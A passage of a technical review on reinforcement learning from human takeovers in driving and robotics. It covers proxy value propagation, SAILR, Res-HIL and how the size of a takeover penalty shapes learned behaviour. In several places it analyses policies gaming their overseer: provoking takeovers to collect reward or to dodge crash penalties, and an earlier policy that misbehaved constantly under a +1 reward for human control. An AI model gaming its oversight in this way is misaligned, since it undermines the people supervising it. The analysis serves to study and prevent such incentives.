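None of these simulations includes a reaction delay. The judge responds to the learner's current proposal, and random timing differs from a consistent half-second lag. When a real person reacts late, RLIF relies on temporal-difference learning to carry the −1 penalty back from the last step before the takeover to the actual mistake.

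Li and colleagues' theory also has no room for delay. It assumes that in every state, the person takes an unsafe action with probability at most $\epsilon$ and misses an unsafe proposal with probability at most $\kappa$. From this they derive a limit on the expected discounted number of failures during training:

$$V_{\pi_b}\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\epsilon+\kappa+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{1-\gamma}K'\right],$$

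where $K'$ is the largest area of the action space that the person accepts in any state. (The printed theorem has $\epsilon^2$ in the last term, but the steps of the proof give $\epsilon$.) With $\epsilon=\kappa=0.001$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $K'=1$, the limit is 10.1 failures. The printed version would give 0.21.

A supervisor who always reacts one second late allows about ten steps of unsafe driving each time. In those states $\kappa$ is close to 1, which makes the guarantee useless. *HAIM-DRL* makes the same two assumptions and accordingly uses a supervisor with seven years of driving experience. It leaves learning from a wider range of drivers to future work.

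### Charging more than one earlier step

Res-HIL allows for some delay by charging several steps. The robot starts with a fixed policy trained on 20 demonstrations, and reinforcement learning trains a second network that adds small corrections. If $t$ is the last step before a takeover, the reward for the step $i$ steps earlier becomes

$$\tilde r_{t-i}=r_{t-i}-\lambda_{\text{int}}\,\rho^{\,i},\qquad i=0,1,2,$$

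with $\lambda_{\text{int}}=0.05$ and $\rho=0.6$. Iavorskaia and colleagues reduce the charge for earlier steps because it is less certain that those steps contributed to the takeover. At seven steps per second, the three steps cover a little over 0.4 seconds. The direct charge therefore misses the mistake if the person needs a full second to react, although temporal-difference learning can still carry some of it further back.

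The penalty counts at most two takeovers per episode, so it never exceeds 0.2 and cannot outweigh the reward of 10 for completing the task, which the robot earns even when a person helped. Once the robot has caused two takeovers, further ones add no penalty. The penalty is better understood as a hint about where things went wrong than as a deterrent.

The penalty appears to help. On an easy peg-insertion task, the full method reached 100% success in 8 minutes. Without the penalty, it had reached 92% after 30 minutes and still needed regular human help. Removing the term that imitates the human's corrections lowered success much further, to 20%, so Res-HIL depends on skilled corrections even though its penalty does not. Iavorskaia and colleagues did not compare the decaying penalty with a single penalty at the start of the takeover, so the experiment is stronger evidence for having a penalty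 than for this timing.

Expert Intervention Learning uses a wider window. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method as marking states as bad from shortly before a takeover until shortly before the person gives control back. The window starts early to allow for reaction time, and it continues into the takeover because the car is still in a bad situation while the person is correcting it. The method needs people to take over consistently, which ordinary drivers are unlikely to do, according to the same paper.

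A longer window before the takeover is more likely to contain the mistake, but it also contains more correct actions. Zhu and colleagues therefore learn a cost for each step by comparing whole stretches of driving. A stretch that ended in a takeover should usually have a higher total cost than one that did not. Actions that appear equally often in both kinds of stretch don't account for this difference, so training is unlikely to give them a high cost.

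The comparison must account for the limit $\alpha$ on accumulated error at which the supervisor takes over, which is higher when the supervisor is distracted. Suppose the supervisor took over during one stretch with a limit of 3, and did not take over during another with a limit of 1. The first stretch must have accumulated an error of more than 3 and the second at most 1, so their order is clear. If the limits were swapped, the order would be unclear, because the first stretch could have accumulated an error of 1.5 and the second 2.5. The method discards such pairs. It gets the limits from the supervisors' grades of their own delay.

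These comparisons alone constrained the learned cost too little, and training on them worked poorly. Zhu and colleagues therefore add random noise to the human's actions and train the network to predict a cost equal to the size of the noise. The policy then learns to copy the human's corrections and to choose actions with a low predicted cost everywhere else. The method assumes that people drive well once they take over, since it gives their own actions a cost of zero. They can take over late, as long as they can roughly judge afterwards how late they were.

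## Proxy value propagation: labelling human and overruled actions

The methods described so far treat a takeover as a cost or a negative reward, and train a critic to predict how much of it each action will lead to. Proxy value propagation (Peng et al., NeurIPS 2023) has no separate takeover cost. It directly sets the target Q-value to +1 for the action the human chose and −1 for the action the human overruled. Training then moves the policy toward actions with high Q-values, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but without a reward function.

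### Two losses and two buffers

The first loss applies only to takeover steps, which the algorithm keeps in a human buffer $\mathcal B_h$:

$$J^{\text{PV}}=\mathbb E_{\mathcal B_h}\Big[\big(Q(s,a_h)-1\big)^2+\big(Q(s,a_n)+1\big)^2\Big].$$

The labels are target values, not rewards, so the algorithm doesn't need the state that would have followed the overruled action. Peng and colleagues could not use a reward of −1 because that state is missing.

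The second loss spreads the labelled values to all other steps, including those in the buffer $\mathcal B_n$ of steps on which the policy drove:

$$J^{\text{TD}}=\mathbb E_{\mathcal B_h\cup\mathcal B_n}\Big[\big(Q(s,\hat a)-\gamma\,Q(s',\pi_n(s'))\big)^2\Big].$$

This is temporal-difference learning without the reward. Setting every Q-value to zero would satisfy it perfectly, so all its information comes from the labels. Peng and colleagues define the target using the best next action. Their driving version builds on TD3, an actor-critic algorithm that uses the policy's own choice in place of the best action.

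Each buffer supplies half of every training batch. If a person drove 2,000 of 40,000 steps, a uniformly drawn batch of 100 would contain about 5 human steps, while a balanced one contains 50. Peng and colleagues give the example of pulling away at the start of a drive, which is rare in the data because it takes only a moment. With uniform sampling, the policy sometimes failed to learn it even after several demonstrations.

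The labels also soften the penalty for a late takeover. If the policy is already braking when the person takes over and brakes, +1 and −1 apply to almost the same action. A smooth network can't fit both labels, so it predicts a value near 0, which removes most of the penalty for braking but also gives it no credit for being correct. The method does not otherwise account for human reaction time.

### What spreads backward

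Suppose a car passes through three states. In A it starts to drift out of its lane, in B it is heading for a row of cones, and in C the cones are so close that the person takes over. The policy drives in A and B, and $\gamma=0.99$.

At first, the policy would still choose the overruled action in C, which has a value of −1. The Q-value of carrying on in B is therefore −0.99, and the Q-value of drifting in A is −0.98. If staying in the lane leads to a drive without any labels, its Q-value is 0, so the policy chooses to stay in the lane.

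The policy then learns from the labels in C to steer away from the cones, as the person did. The target for B now uses that action's value, +1, so the earlier values change sign.

| | Policy would repeat the overruled action in C | Policy would copy the human in C |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the policy's action in C | −1 | +1 |
| Q-value of carrying on in B | −0.99 | 0.99 |
| Q-value of drifting in A | −0.98 | 0.98 |
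| Q-value of staying in the lane in A | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted takeover cost of drifting in A | 9.4 | 0 |

The −1 therefore discourages the drift only until the policy learns to recover from it. This period is even shorter in the discrete-action version, which builds on deep Q-learning. There, the next action is always the one with the highest Q-value, so the −1 stops spreading as soon as the critic ranks the human's action above the overruled one.

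The last row of the table shows a takeover critic, like the one in expert-guided policy optimization, for a takeover of ten steps. Its cost accumulates over the takeover, but the labels never push a value below −1, however long the person drives. When the policy can handle the cones by itself, the predicted cost of drifting falls to zero, the same as for staying in the lane. So a takeover critic never makes drifting look better than staying in the lane, although proxy values can.

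In this example, the states near a takeover become attractive. The incentive resembles the one from a +1 reward for human control, which led an earlier policy to misbehave constantly. It is much weaker here because labelled values don't accumulate, so human control is worth at most 1, while that reward added up to 100 under permanent human control. The +1 in the table is an upper limit because the human's action also appears in the second loss. If both losses count equally and an unlabelled road follows, the action's value settles at 0.5.

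Ordinary driving is also usually worth more than 0. Peng and colleagues advised participants to drive the first one or two episodes entirely by themselves, so there are labelled steps all along normal roads. If the next labelled step is ten steps ahead and the policy has learned to copy it, staying in the lane is worth about 0.90, and drifting gains only 0.08.

The same mechanism may explain how the policy learns to make progress without a driving reward. Discounting makes labelled states more valuable the sooner the car reaches them, and many of them lie further along the road. A parked car never reaches them, and if the person takes over to get it moving, staying parked receives a −1. Peng and colleagues did not measure whether their policies tended to drive towards places where people had taken over. Any such tendency can't have been strong, since the policies reached their destination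 in 86% of unaided tests in MetaDrive.

### Keeping the values bounded

Multiplying out the first loss shows how it relates to conservative Q-learning:

$$\big(Q(s,a_h)-1\big)^2+\big(Q(s,a_n)+1\big)^2=2\big(Q(s,a_n)-Q(s,a_h)\big)+Q(s,a_n)^2+Q(s,a_h)^2+2.$$

The first part on the right is twice the ranking term in the human copilot method. By itself, this term has no minimum, because raising one value and lowering the other always reduces it. Adding the two squares creates a minimum, where the values are +1 and −1.

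When Peng and colleagues used the ranking term alone in CARLA, the success rate fell from 0.73 to 0.27. The Q-values grew much larger, and the values of human and overruled actions became hard to tell apart. Peng and colleagues explain that with this term alone, the value of an extreme human action, such as full throttle, rises without limit, so the policy quickly adopts such actions.

The control device matters because people using a gamepad tend to push the stick as far as it goes. Agents trained by the copilot method with a gamepad never reached their destination in tests. With bounded labels, the success rate in MetaDrive was 0.92 with a gamepad, 0.86 with a keyboard and 0.81 with a steering wheel. The gamepad and wheel figures have no error ranges, so this order may be due to chance.

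### Results in CARLA and Grand Theft Auto V

In CARLA, people used a steering wheel to supervise a policy that saw the road from above. They supervised 24,000 steps and drove for 6,600 of them. Without help, the trained policy reached its destination in 73% of drives and covered 92% of the route on average. After a million training steps with a driving reward, TD3, the underlying algorithm, never reached a destination and covered 11% of the route.

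Three other methods with human takeovers used the same total number of steps. Intervention weighted regression had a success rate of 0.60, HG-DAgger 0.47 and the copilot method 0.40. Peng and colleagues trained and tested all of them in the same town, so these scores don't measure how well the policies would perform on unfamiliar roads.

Peng and colleagues also built a driving task in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The policy learned it in 20,000 steps, or 16 minutes, with only 1,200 steps of human driving. TD3 needed 300,000 steps to do about as well. Training used only two scenes, and the test used only one new scene.

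For all of these results, Peng and colleagues tested each policy repeatedly during training and reported the score of its best saved version. This favours methods whose performance fluctuates. The published scores are therefore probably somewhat higher than a user would get by stopping training at a fixed time.

### Removing one part at a time

Removing temporal-difference learning caused the largest drop in MetaDrive, leaving a success rate of 0.22. Spreading the labels is therefore essential, but this experiment stopped both positive and negative values from spreading, so it can't show whether the −1 helps beyond the step where the takeover happened.

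In CARLA, Peng and colleagues tested these changes:

| Version | Human-controlled steps | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 6,600 | 0.73 |
| Driving reward added | 4,400 | 0.47 |
| Batches not balanced | 2,800 | 0.33 |
| Steps driven by the policy discarded | 4,200 | 0.33 |
| Ranking term instead of labels | 8,000 | 0.27 |
| Policy with random variation | 12,300 | 0.20 |

Only the full method has an error range (± 0.08), so the other versions were probably single runs. The version without balanced batches received less than half as much human driving as the full method, which may partly explain its lower score. A lack of human driving can't explain the result for the policy with random variation, which did worst even though people drove for about half of its training.

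That version uses soft actor-critic. Supervisors reported that the car oscillated and that it was hard to intervene in time when it suddenly turned towards the roadside. However, making the copilot method's policy deterministic lowered its success rate from 0.40 to 0.20.

Adding the driving reward also lowered the success rate in MetaDrive from 0.86 to 0.76. Peng and colleagues suggest that the reward may conflict with what people want. The difference in scale is another likely reason, since a driving reward adds up to hundreds of points over an episode and would outweigh labels of +1 and −1.

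### The supervisors' experience

Peng and colleagues asked five students, all with driving licences and experience of video games, to rate each method from 1 to 5 on compliance, performance and stress. Compliance measured how well the car did what the students wanted, and performance measured how quickly and well it learned. A high stress score meant that supervising was relaxing.

| Method | Compliance | Performance | Stress (higher is better) |
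|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy value propagation | 4.8 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Intervention weighted regression | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Human copilot method | 3.0 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| HG-DAgger | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 |

Each participant used the methods in random order, which reduces the effect of practice. With five people, the difference in stress between the top two methods is too small to mean much, but the copilot method was clearly more tiring. Peng and colleagues credit much of the comfort to the deterministic policy, which doesn't jitter, so the ratings are weak evidence that the labels help.

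### Adding imitation for real robots

The labels leave a gap between the human's action and the overruled one. The critic has to guess the values of all other actions, and the policy may find one that it wrongly rates above the human's. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, reduce this risk by also training the policy to imitate the human on takeover steps. The policy in their method, PVP4Real, minimizes

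$$-\mathbb E\big[Q(s,\pi_n(s))\big]-\mathbb E\big[I(s)\log\pi_n(a_h\mid s)\big].$$

They trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot from scratch. Each run took 2,000 steps and about 7 minutes of supervision, and finished within 15 minutes including computing time. In a corridor, using camera and depth images, the robot avoided fixed obstacles in 85% of trials and a moving person in 90%. Behavior cloning on a similar amount of human data succeeded in 50% and 45%. When the four-legged robot had to follow a person who turned sharply, a movement absent from training, it succeeded in all 20 trials and the cloned policy in none.

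These experiments show that the approach can work with noisy sensors and real delays, though at much lower speeds than a car's. They don't show how much the −1 label contributes, because the only comparison on the robots was with behavior cloning, which does not train on the robot's own mistakes. In MetaDrive, with a simulated expert as guardian, PVP4Real needed fewer takeovers than the original method.

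### Labelling the states the car would have reached

*Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* forecasts what would have followed the overruled action, which proxy value propagation does not do. The program calculates where the car would go if it kept repeating the policy's action, and shows the supervisor this path. If the supervisor takes over, the method assumes that the supervisor's action would also have been better than the policy's in the next few forecast states $\tilde s$.

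The policy learns from these comparisons without a critic. For each one, it minimizes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi_n(a_h\mid\tilde s)-\beta\log\pi_n(a_n\mid\tilde s)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta=0.1$. The loss falls when the human's action becomes more likely and the overruled action less likely. A second term trains the policy to imitate the human in the states the person actually drove through. Temporal-difference learning carries information about a takeover backward to earlier steps, whereas this method carries it forward to dangerous states that the takeover prevented.

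With human supervisors and 10,000 steps in MetaDrive, the new method had a success rate of 0.76 ± 0.07, against 0.46 ± 0.08 for proxy value propagation. People drove for 2,900 steps with the new method and 4,900 with proxy value propagation. With a simulated expert whose own success rate was 0.83, the new method reached 0.80 after 6,000 steps, while proxy value propagation reached 0.56 after 10,000. The simulated expert used the same takeover rule for both, so the advantage doesn't depend on showing people the forecast. Peng and colleagues had trained for 40,000 steps to reach 0.86, so these shorter runs are better evidence of faster learning than of a better final policy.

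The researchers also tested how much the overruled actions contribute. The full method succeeded in 81% of tests with the simulated expert. The rate fell to 36% when they kept the forecast states but only imitated the human's action there, and to 38% when they replaced each overruled action with a random one. The overruled actions therefore matter a great deal, at least in this method. Training on the comparisons alone gave a success rate of only 4%, so they can't replace imitation.

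The forecast can't extend very far, because a correction that suits the present may be wrong a second later. Four steps, or 0.4 seconds, worked best. The researchers also prove a bound on how far the policy's return can fall short of the human's:

$$J(\pi_h)-J(\pi_n)\le\frac{U}{1-\gamma}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon+4(\beta M+\log2)\,\delta_{\text{pref}}}{2\beta}+\frac{\beta M^2}{8}}+2\,\delta_{\text{dist}}\right).$$

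Here $\epsilon$ is the remaining training error, and $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ measures, from 0 to 1, how wrong the assumed comparisons are. $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ is the mismatch between the states in the comparisons and those the policy visits. $U$ and $M$ limit how much Q-values and log-probabilities vary between actions. A longer forecast reduces $\delta_{\text{dist}}$ but increases $\delta_{\text{pref}}$. The bound explains this trade-off but is too loose to help choose the length, because the shortfall can never exceed $U/(1-\gamma)$, and with $\beta=0.1$ the bound is already above that when $\delta_{\text{pref}}$ reaches about 0.07.

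### Value distributions and a real car

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Human-AI Collaboration*, replace each Q-value with a normal distribution that has a mean $Q$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. The labels are still +1 and −1, but the error for a human action becomes roughly

$$\frac{(1-Q)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log\sigma .$$

The first term weights errors more heavily when the critic is more confident, that is, when $\sigma$ is smaller. An error of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the term when $\sigma=0.5$, but only 0.125 when $\sigma=1$.

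After 50,000 steps in MetaDrive, this distributional version had a success rate of 0.83 ± 0.05, against 0.81 ± 0.04 for the original. With three runs of each, that difference could easily be due to chance. The new version's average safety cost per test drive was much lower, at 0.31 against 0.898 ± 0.15. However, the original's figure is identical to the one Peng and colleagues had published, so it may not come from a new run. The distributional version also uses a policy with random variation, which suggests that randomness alone did not cause the poor result in CARLA.

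The same group used the method, under the name H-DSAC, to train a real vehicle on the campus roads of Tianjin University. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *From Learning to Mastery* that training took 100,000 steps, or about two hours, although at ten steps per second it would be closer to three. Other software detected obstacles and converted them into 240 distances like those in MetaDrive, and the vehicle learned from these rather than from raw images.

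People took over frequently during the first 10,000 steps, then less often until about step 50,000, when the researchers introduced pedestrians, cyclists and other traffic. Takeovers rose briefly and fell again. By step 80,000 the vehicle could complete the training route alone. It also drove a second route, where it passed a stationary vehicle and crossed a busy intersection. Li and colleagues don't say how many test drives they made or how many failed, and they tried no other method on the vehicle. The test shows that such training is feasible on real roads, but not how reliable the resulting policy is.

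The later paper's simulation results do not independently support the distributional version, because H-DSAC's success rate, return and safety costs match those in the earlier paper to the last digit. The reported safety cost of proxy value propagation fell from 0.898 to 0.65, while its average return stayed exactly the same. The distributional version still looks safer, but by a smaller margin.

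### When the human drives badly

All of these methods assume that the human's action is good. Proxy value propagation labels a wrong human action +1 and a correct proposal that the person overruled −1. Nothing else in training can correct these labels, because without a reward a crash carries no penalty. Peng and colleagues recognize the problem and suggest adding a penalty for bad outcomes, so that training can penalize poor demonstrations.

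They also write that their appendix will show that poor human actions damage learning. It contains no such experiment, only a bound on the expected discounted number of undesired actions during training:

$$S_{\pi_b}\le\frac{\kappa+\epsilon\,\psi}{1-\gamma}.$$

$\epsilon$ and $\kappa$ are again the human's rates of bad actions and of missed bad proposals, and $\psi$ is the takeover rate. With $\epsilon=\kappa=0.001$, $\psi=0.37$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 0.14. Worse human driving raises the bound, but it covers only the mixed policy and doesn't predict what the policy will learn.

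Xue and colleagues' experiment with inexperienced students comes closest to a real test. Proxy value propagation had a success rate of only 17% in it, although the task was also harder in other ways.

Even a skilled person may train the policy poorly if they are inconsistent. The published code, metadriverse's *pvp*, includes advice on failed runs in MiniGrid, a simple maze task in which the policy sees only nearby squares and has no memory. The code's developer always walks round a room counterclockwise until reaching the door. If a person sometimes turned left and sometimes right in situations that look identical to the policy, each turn would receive +1 on some occasions and −1 on others. Both values would average out near 0, and the policy would not learn which way to turn, even though either turn would have worked.

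Li and colleagues let the policy improve on its human teacher in a second stage of training. They copy the human-guided policy and train the copy on a driving reward for another 950,000 steps, without a person. The original now acts as guardian. The copy drives only if the probability that it would earn a higher return is above 85%:

$$P=1-\Phi\left(\frac{Q_g-Q_r}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+\sigma_g^2}}\right)>0.85 ,$$

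where $r$ stands for the reward-trained copy, $g$ for the human-guided policy, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the copy's action has an expected return of 52 and the original's has 50. If both standard deviations are 2, the probability is 76% and the original drives. If both are 1, it is 92% and the copy drives.

The success rate rose from 0.83 to 0.91, and the safety cost fell from 0.31 to 0.16. In one crowded scene, the human-guided policy waited behind other vehicles, while the new method overtook them. The guardian also reduced the temporary drop in performance when training switched to a driving reward, from 70% to 20%. The improvement required a reward function and about 140 further safety violations, both of which the human-guided stage was meant to avoid.

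Li and colleagues also offer a guarantee for this stage, but it can't be correct as printed:

$$J(\pi_b)\ge J(\pi_g)-(1-\beta)\frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma_{\max}\,\Phi^{-1}(\delta)}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the weighted share of steps on which the original drives, and $\sigma_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the standard deviations. With their setting of $\delta=0.15$, $\Phi^{-1}(\delta)$ is about −1.04, so according to the formula the mixed policy will outperform the human-guided one, and the improvement will even be larger when the estimates are less certain.

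In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) also train a policy on human corrections and a reward function together, assuming that both may be flawed.

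## How the size of the penalty affects driving

The policy may still gain by provoking takeovers if the penalty is too small, and may become timid if it is too large. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, give the clearest theory of this trade-off. Their method, SAILR, ends the policy's episode at each takeover and adds a fixed penalty. They prove bounds, which depend on the size of that penalty, on the performance the policy loses and the danger it poses once the guardian is gone.

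### Ending the episode at a takeover

SAILR's switch compares dangers. Let $\bar Q(s,a)$ be the estimated chance of reaching an unsafe state if the vehicle performs action $a$ now and the guardian drives afterwards. The guardian takes over when the policy's action is more dangerous than its own by more than a threshold:

$$\bar Q(s,a_n)-\bar Q(s,\pi_h)>\eta .$$

This resembles the switch in TS2C, with predicted danger in place of expected return.

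In the policy's training data, an overruled action earns a negative reward $R$ and leads to an artificial final state with no further reward. The guardian actually steers the vehicle to safety, but the training data don't include this. Because the overruled action has a next state, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can learn from it. The policy also gets no credit for the guardian's driving. In the invented example, swerving earned 90 points because the guardian completed the drive. Under SAILR, swerving at the start of the drive would earn only $R$.

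The future reward lost at a takeover is often much larger than the explicit penalty $R$. Losing all future reward was the only penalty in Kendall and colleagues' real-car training. In one experiment, a simulated point robot earned up to 10 points per step for moving fast along a circle, and the explicit penalty was 2. At $\gamma=0.99$, a robot that averaged 1 point per step would lose about 100 points of future reward at a takeover.

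The disadvantage is that the policy learns nothing from the guardian's recoveries. That is wasteful when a person did the driving, as in the copilot experiments. Li and colleagues also object that nobody can instantly reset a real vehicle after a takeover. A car could keep moving and start a new episode when the guardian gives control back, but SAILR's guarantees are averages over the usual starting situations, which don't include the moments after a rescue.

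### Two bounds

Suppose training produces a policy $\pi_n$ whose return, penalties included, is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Let $\pi^*$ be any other policy to compare it with, such as a skilled driver, and let $P(\pi^*)$ be the chance that the guardian would overrule that driver at some point (later steps count for less, as in a discounted return). If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, then

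$$V(\pi^*)-V(\pi_n)\le\Big(|R|+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big)P(\pi^*)+\varepsilon,\qquad D(\pi_n)\le D(\pi_b)+\frac{\varepsilon}{|R|}.$$

Here $V$ is the return without a guardian and $D$ is the discounted chance of reaching an unsafe state. As before, $\pi_b$ is the mixed policy, so the second bound limits the extra danger from removing the guardian.

The first bound allows for the reward the skilled driver would lose in training if the guardian overruled them, which is the penalty plus at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ points of future reward. For the second bound, each takeover subtracts $|R|$ from the policy's reward, so a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best can have a takeover chance of at most $\varepsilon/|R|$. Removing the guardian changes nothing on drives where it would never have stepped in.

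With $\gamma=0.99$ and $P(\pi^*)=0.01$, the bounds are:

| Penalty $\lvert R\rvert$ | Training error $\varepsilon$ | Greatest loss of return | Greatest extra danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.51 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 50 | 52 | 0.5 |

The highest possible return is 100. In the first two rows, where the training error is 0.5, the larger penalty makes the limit on extra danger a hundred times smaller in exchange for about one point of return. Keeping the error at 0.5 is much harder with the larger penalty, though, because the error includes the penalties. A 1% chance of a takeover adds 0.01 to the error when $|R|=1$ and a full point when $|R|=100$. If the error grows in proportion to the penalty, as in the last row, the safety advantage disappears and the possible loss of return is far greater. Wagener and colleagues also warn that very large penalties make estimates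 of the return noisy, which can destabilize training.

The guardian's strictness can matter more than the penalty. Suppose an over-cautious guardian overrules the skilled driver on 20% of drives instead of 1%. With a training error of 0.5 and $|R|=1$, the possible loss rises from 1.51 to 20.7. At $|R|=100$, it reaches 40.5. Nearly all of the loss at the smaller penalty is future reward that the takeovers cut off, so reducing the penalty further would hardly help. A guardian that never overrules the skilled driver adds no loss at any penalty.

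The second bound compares the policy only with the mixed policy, which may also be dangerous. A full guarantee must also include the guardian's danger and a term of at least $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ for risky actions that the switch allows. In one version of the point-robot experiment, the threshold $\eta$ was 0.08, which makes this term at least 8. Because a probability can't exceed 1, the guarantee is uninformative in that case. It is useful only when the threshold is very close to zero and the estimates of danger are accurate.

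### When a small penalty is enough

If the guardian would accept at least one action in every state, any negative $R$ makes the best policy avoid takeovers completely. A policy that the guardian sometimes overrules can be improved by choosing an accepted action at those moments. The new policy keeps all the reward earned up to that point, avoids the penalty and may earn more afterwards, so it is better whether the penalty is 0.1 or 100. SAILR's switch always leaves an accepted action available because it never rejects the least dangerous one.

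This argument relies on rewards never being negative, but many driving rewards include negative values, such as MetaDrive's −5 for a crash. When a crash is likely, a policy might learn to trigger a takeover with a penalty of 1, because ending the episode would avoid the −5.

The argument also fails if the guardian reacts when no acceptable action is left. Imagine a car that enters a bend too fast. By the time the guardian objects, every steering angle leads off the road, but the car has already earned reward for its speed. Wagener and colleagues construct a similar case, in which one choice earns 1 point but makes a takeover unavoidable $T$ steps later, while the alternative earns nothing. The first choice is worth

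$$1-\gamma^{T}|R| ,$$

so the policy prefers it unless $|R|>\gamma^{-T}$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the penalty must exceed 1.01 if the takeover comes one step later, 2.7 if it comes 100 steps later, and 152 if it comes 500 steps later. No finite penalty is large enough for every delay.

The expert-guided method's switch meets the condition at its usual threshold of 0.05. MetaDrive's action square has an area of 4, so the expert's probability density averages 0.25 across it, and at least one action must have a density above the threshold. At a threshold of 1.0, the switch probably does not meet the condition, which would explain the runaway multiplier there.

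Distance rules and AGSA's learned gate do not meet the condition, because they do not depend on the proposed action. Once the car is in a state that triggers them, no proposed action can prevent the takeover. The same is true once a person who reacts late has decided to take the wheel. With such guardians, the penalty has to outweigh whatever the policy gained on its way into the situation.

Wagener and colleagues compared two guardians in experiments with the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The robot earned reward for speed and had to keep one part of its body within a range of heights. The simple guardian predicted the height one step ahead and took over if the prediction fell outside a slightly narrower range. With this guardian, the robot never broke the height limit during training, but it was consistently unsafe after the guardian was removed. When trained with a guardian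 that planned 16 steps ahead, it was consistently safe afterwards. Wagener and colleagues think the simple guardian probably intervened when no acceptable action remained.

When the experiment was repeated with different penalties, a larger penalty made the robot safer after training with both guardians but lowered its return, as the bounds suggest. It also made the robot learn safe behaviour sooner. With the planning guardian, any penalty above zero was enough to produce a safe policy, whereas the simple guardian needed a relatively large one. This is good evidence that the right size depends on the guardian, although results from a running robot may not carry over to a car in traffic.

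### Fixed weights in driving

Xue and colleagues set the penalty in TS2C to 1 per step of guardian control without tuning it. In MetaDrive, a car travelling at 30 km/h covers about 0.8 metres in a 0.1-second step and earns a driving reward of roughly 0.8 points. The penalty therefore slightly more than cancels the reward earned while the guardian drives. The learner gains little by provoking a long takeover, which may be why an untuned value worked. If the reward were ten times larger, the same penalty would cancel only about an eighth of it.

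When Xue and colleagues tested TS2C without the penalty, they compared only penalties of 0 and 1. Their results show that TS2C benefits from a penalty, but not whether 0.3 or 5 would work better than 1.

The copilot method also fixes the weight of its takeover cost at 1. Because there is no driving reward, the ranking term sets the scale of the proxy value. If that term and the squared error have equal weight at some step, the value $Q$ of the human's action settles 0.5 above its target $y$, because $(y-Q)^2-Q$ is smallest at $Q=y+0.5$. The cosine cost can reach 2, so a strong disagreement with the human can outweigh the direct advantage that the ranking term gives to an action.

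Li and colleagues removed the cosine cost or replaced it with a constant, but did not try it at other weights, such as 0.1 or 10. For these two driving methods, the experiments support having a penalty but give almost no guidance on its size. The half-cheetah results suggest that safety and return would move in opposite directions as the weight grew, but they do not show which weight would best balance the two for a car.

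### A multiplier as the price of a budget

In expert-guided policy optimization, the adjustable multiplier is the penalty for each takeover step. At the best solution, it equals the return the policy would gain if the budget allowed one more takeover step.

The invented example makes this concrete. Driving earned 60 points with 5 takeover steps, and swerving earned 90 with 40. A policy that mixes the two can earn

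$$60+\frac{30}{35}(C-5)$$

points with a budget of $C$ steps, for any $C$ between 5 and 40. Each extra step is worth about 0.86 points, so the multiplier should settle at 0.86. This is also the break-even penalty from before. At that price, driving and swerving both score about 55.7, so the policy has no reason to prefer either, and the budget determines how often it swerves.

With a fixed weight, the designer knows the size of the penalty but can't predict how many takeovers the policy will cause. A budget is easier to choose, since most people understand four seconds of help per drive more easily than a penalty of 0.86 points.

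If the policy cannot meet the takeover budget, an adaptive multiplier can grow without limit. A fixed penalty fails less severely because it stays the same while the policy pursues the driving reward. Wagener and colleagues also favor fixed penalties because adjusting the policy and the multiplier together tends to be numerically unstable. SAILR outperformed a multiplier-based method in the point-robot task, but that method trained without a guardian, so the result does not isolate the effect of a fixed penalty. Peng and colleagues compared two ways of adjusting their multiplier, so their comparison does not test a fixed penalty either. A fair test in driving would replace the multiplier with a well-tuned constant and keep everything else the same, including the guardian.

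Some methods include a penalty in their objective without making its size clear. *UniIntervene* (2026), the predecessor of *UniIntervene++*, trains robot arms to maximize

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t-\lambda_{\text{int}}\,y_t\Big],$$

where $y_t=1$ on steps when a person intervenes. The published settings list many other weights but no value for $\lambda_{\text{int}}$. Compared with HIL-SERL, human control fell from 34.3% to 14.6% of steps, and average success rose from 81% to 88%. The likely reason is that a learned recovery module took over much of the rescuing. The improvement therefore gives no indication of how large a penalty should be.

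*UniIntervene++* applies penalties to a scheduler, which decides whether the robot's policy or one of two automated helpers should be in control. The scheduler receives one penalty for each call to a helper and another for how long the chosen controller runs, while the policy keeps its ordinary reward. Badly chosen penalties may give the robot too much or too little help, but they don't directly teach it to avoid useful actions. This scheme would be harder to use with a human guardian who decides when to take over, because there is no scheduler to penalize.

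### Penalties for corrections by a safety filter

With safety filters, which change an unsafe action as little as possible, the penalty can depend on the size of the change. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained a policy to fly a small drone with the reward

$$r-\alpha\,\lVert a_n-\hat a\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\hat a$ is the filtered action and $\alpha$ is the weight. They tried several forms of penalty and got the best results with the squared size of the correction.

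In theory, the penalty weight should hardly matter here either. Proposing an action beyond the safe limit earns no extra reward, because the filter will replace it, so even a small penalty should be enough to keep the policy within the limit. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore expect an ideal policy never to trigger a correction. They warn that in practice the weight affects how the trained policy behaves, and that its actions are not guaranteed to always be safe.

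Random variation in the policy's actions probably explains part of this. A policy that aims exactly at the limit will often overshoot it, so training with the penalty leads it to leave a margin. A larger weight favors a wider margin. For a car, this could mean taking corners more slowly than safety requires.

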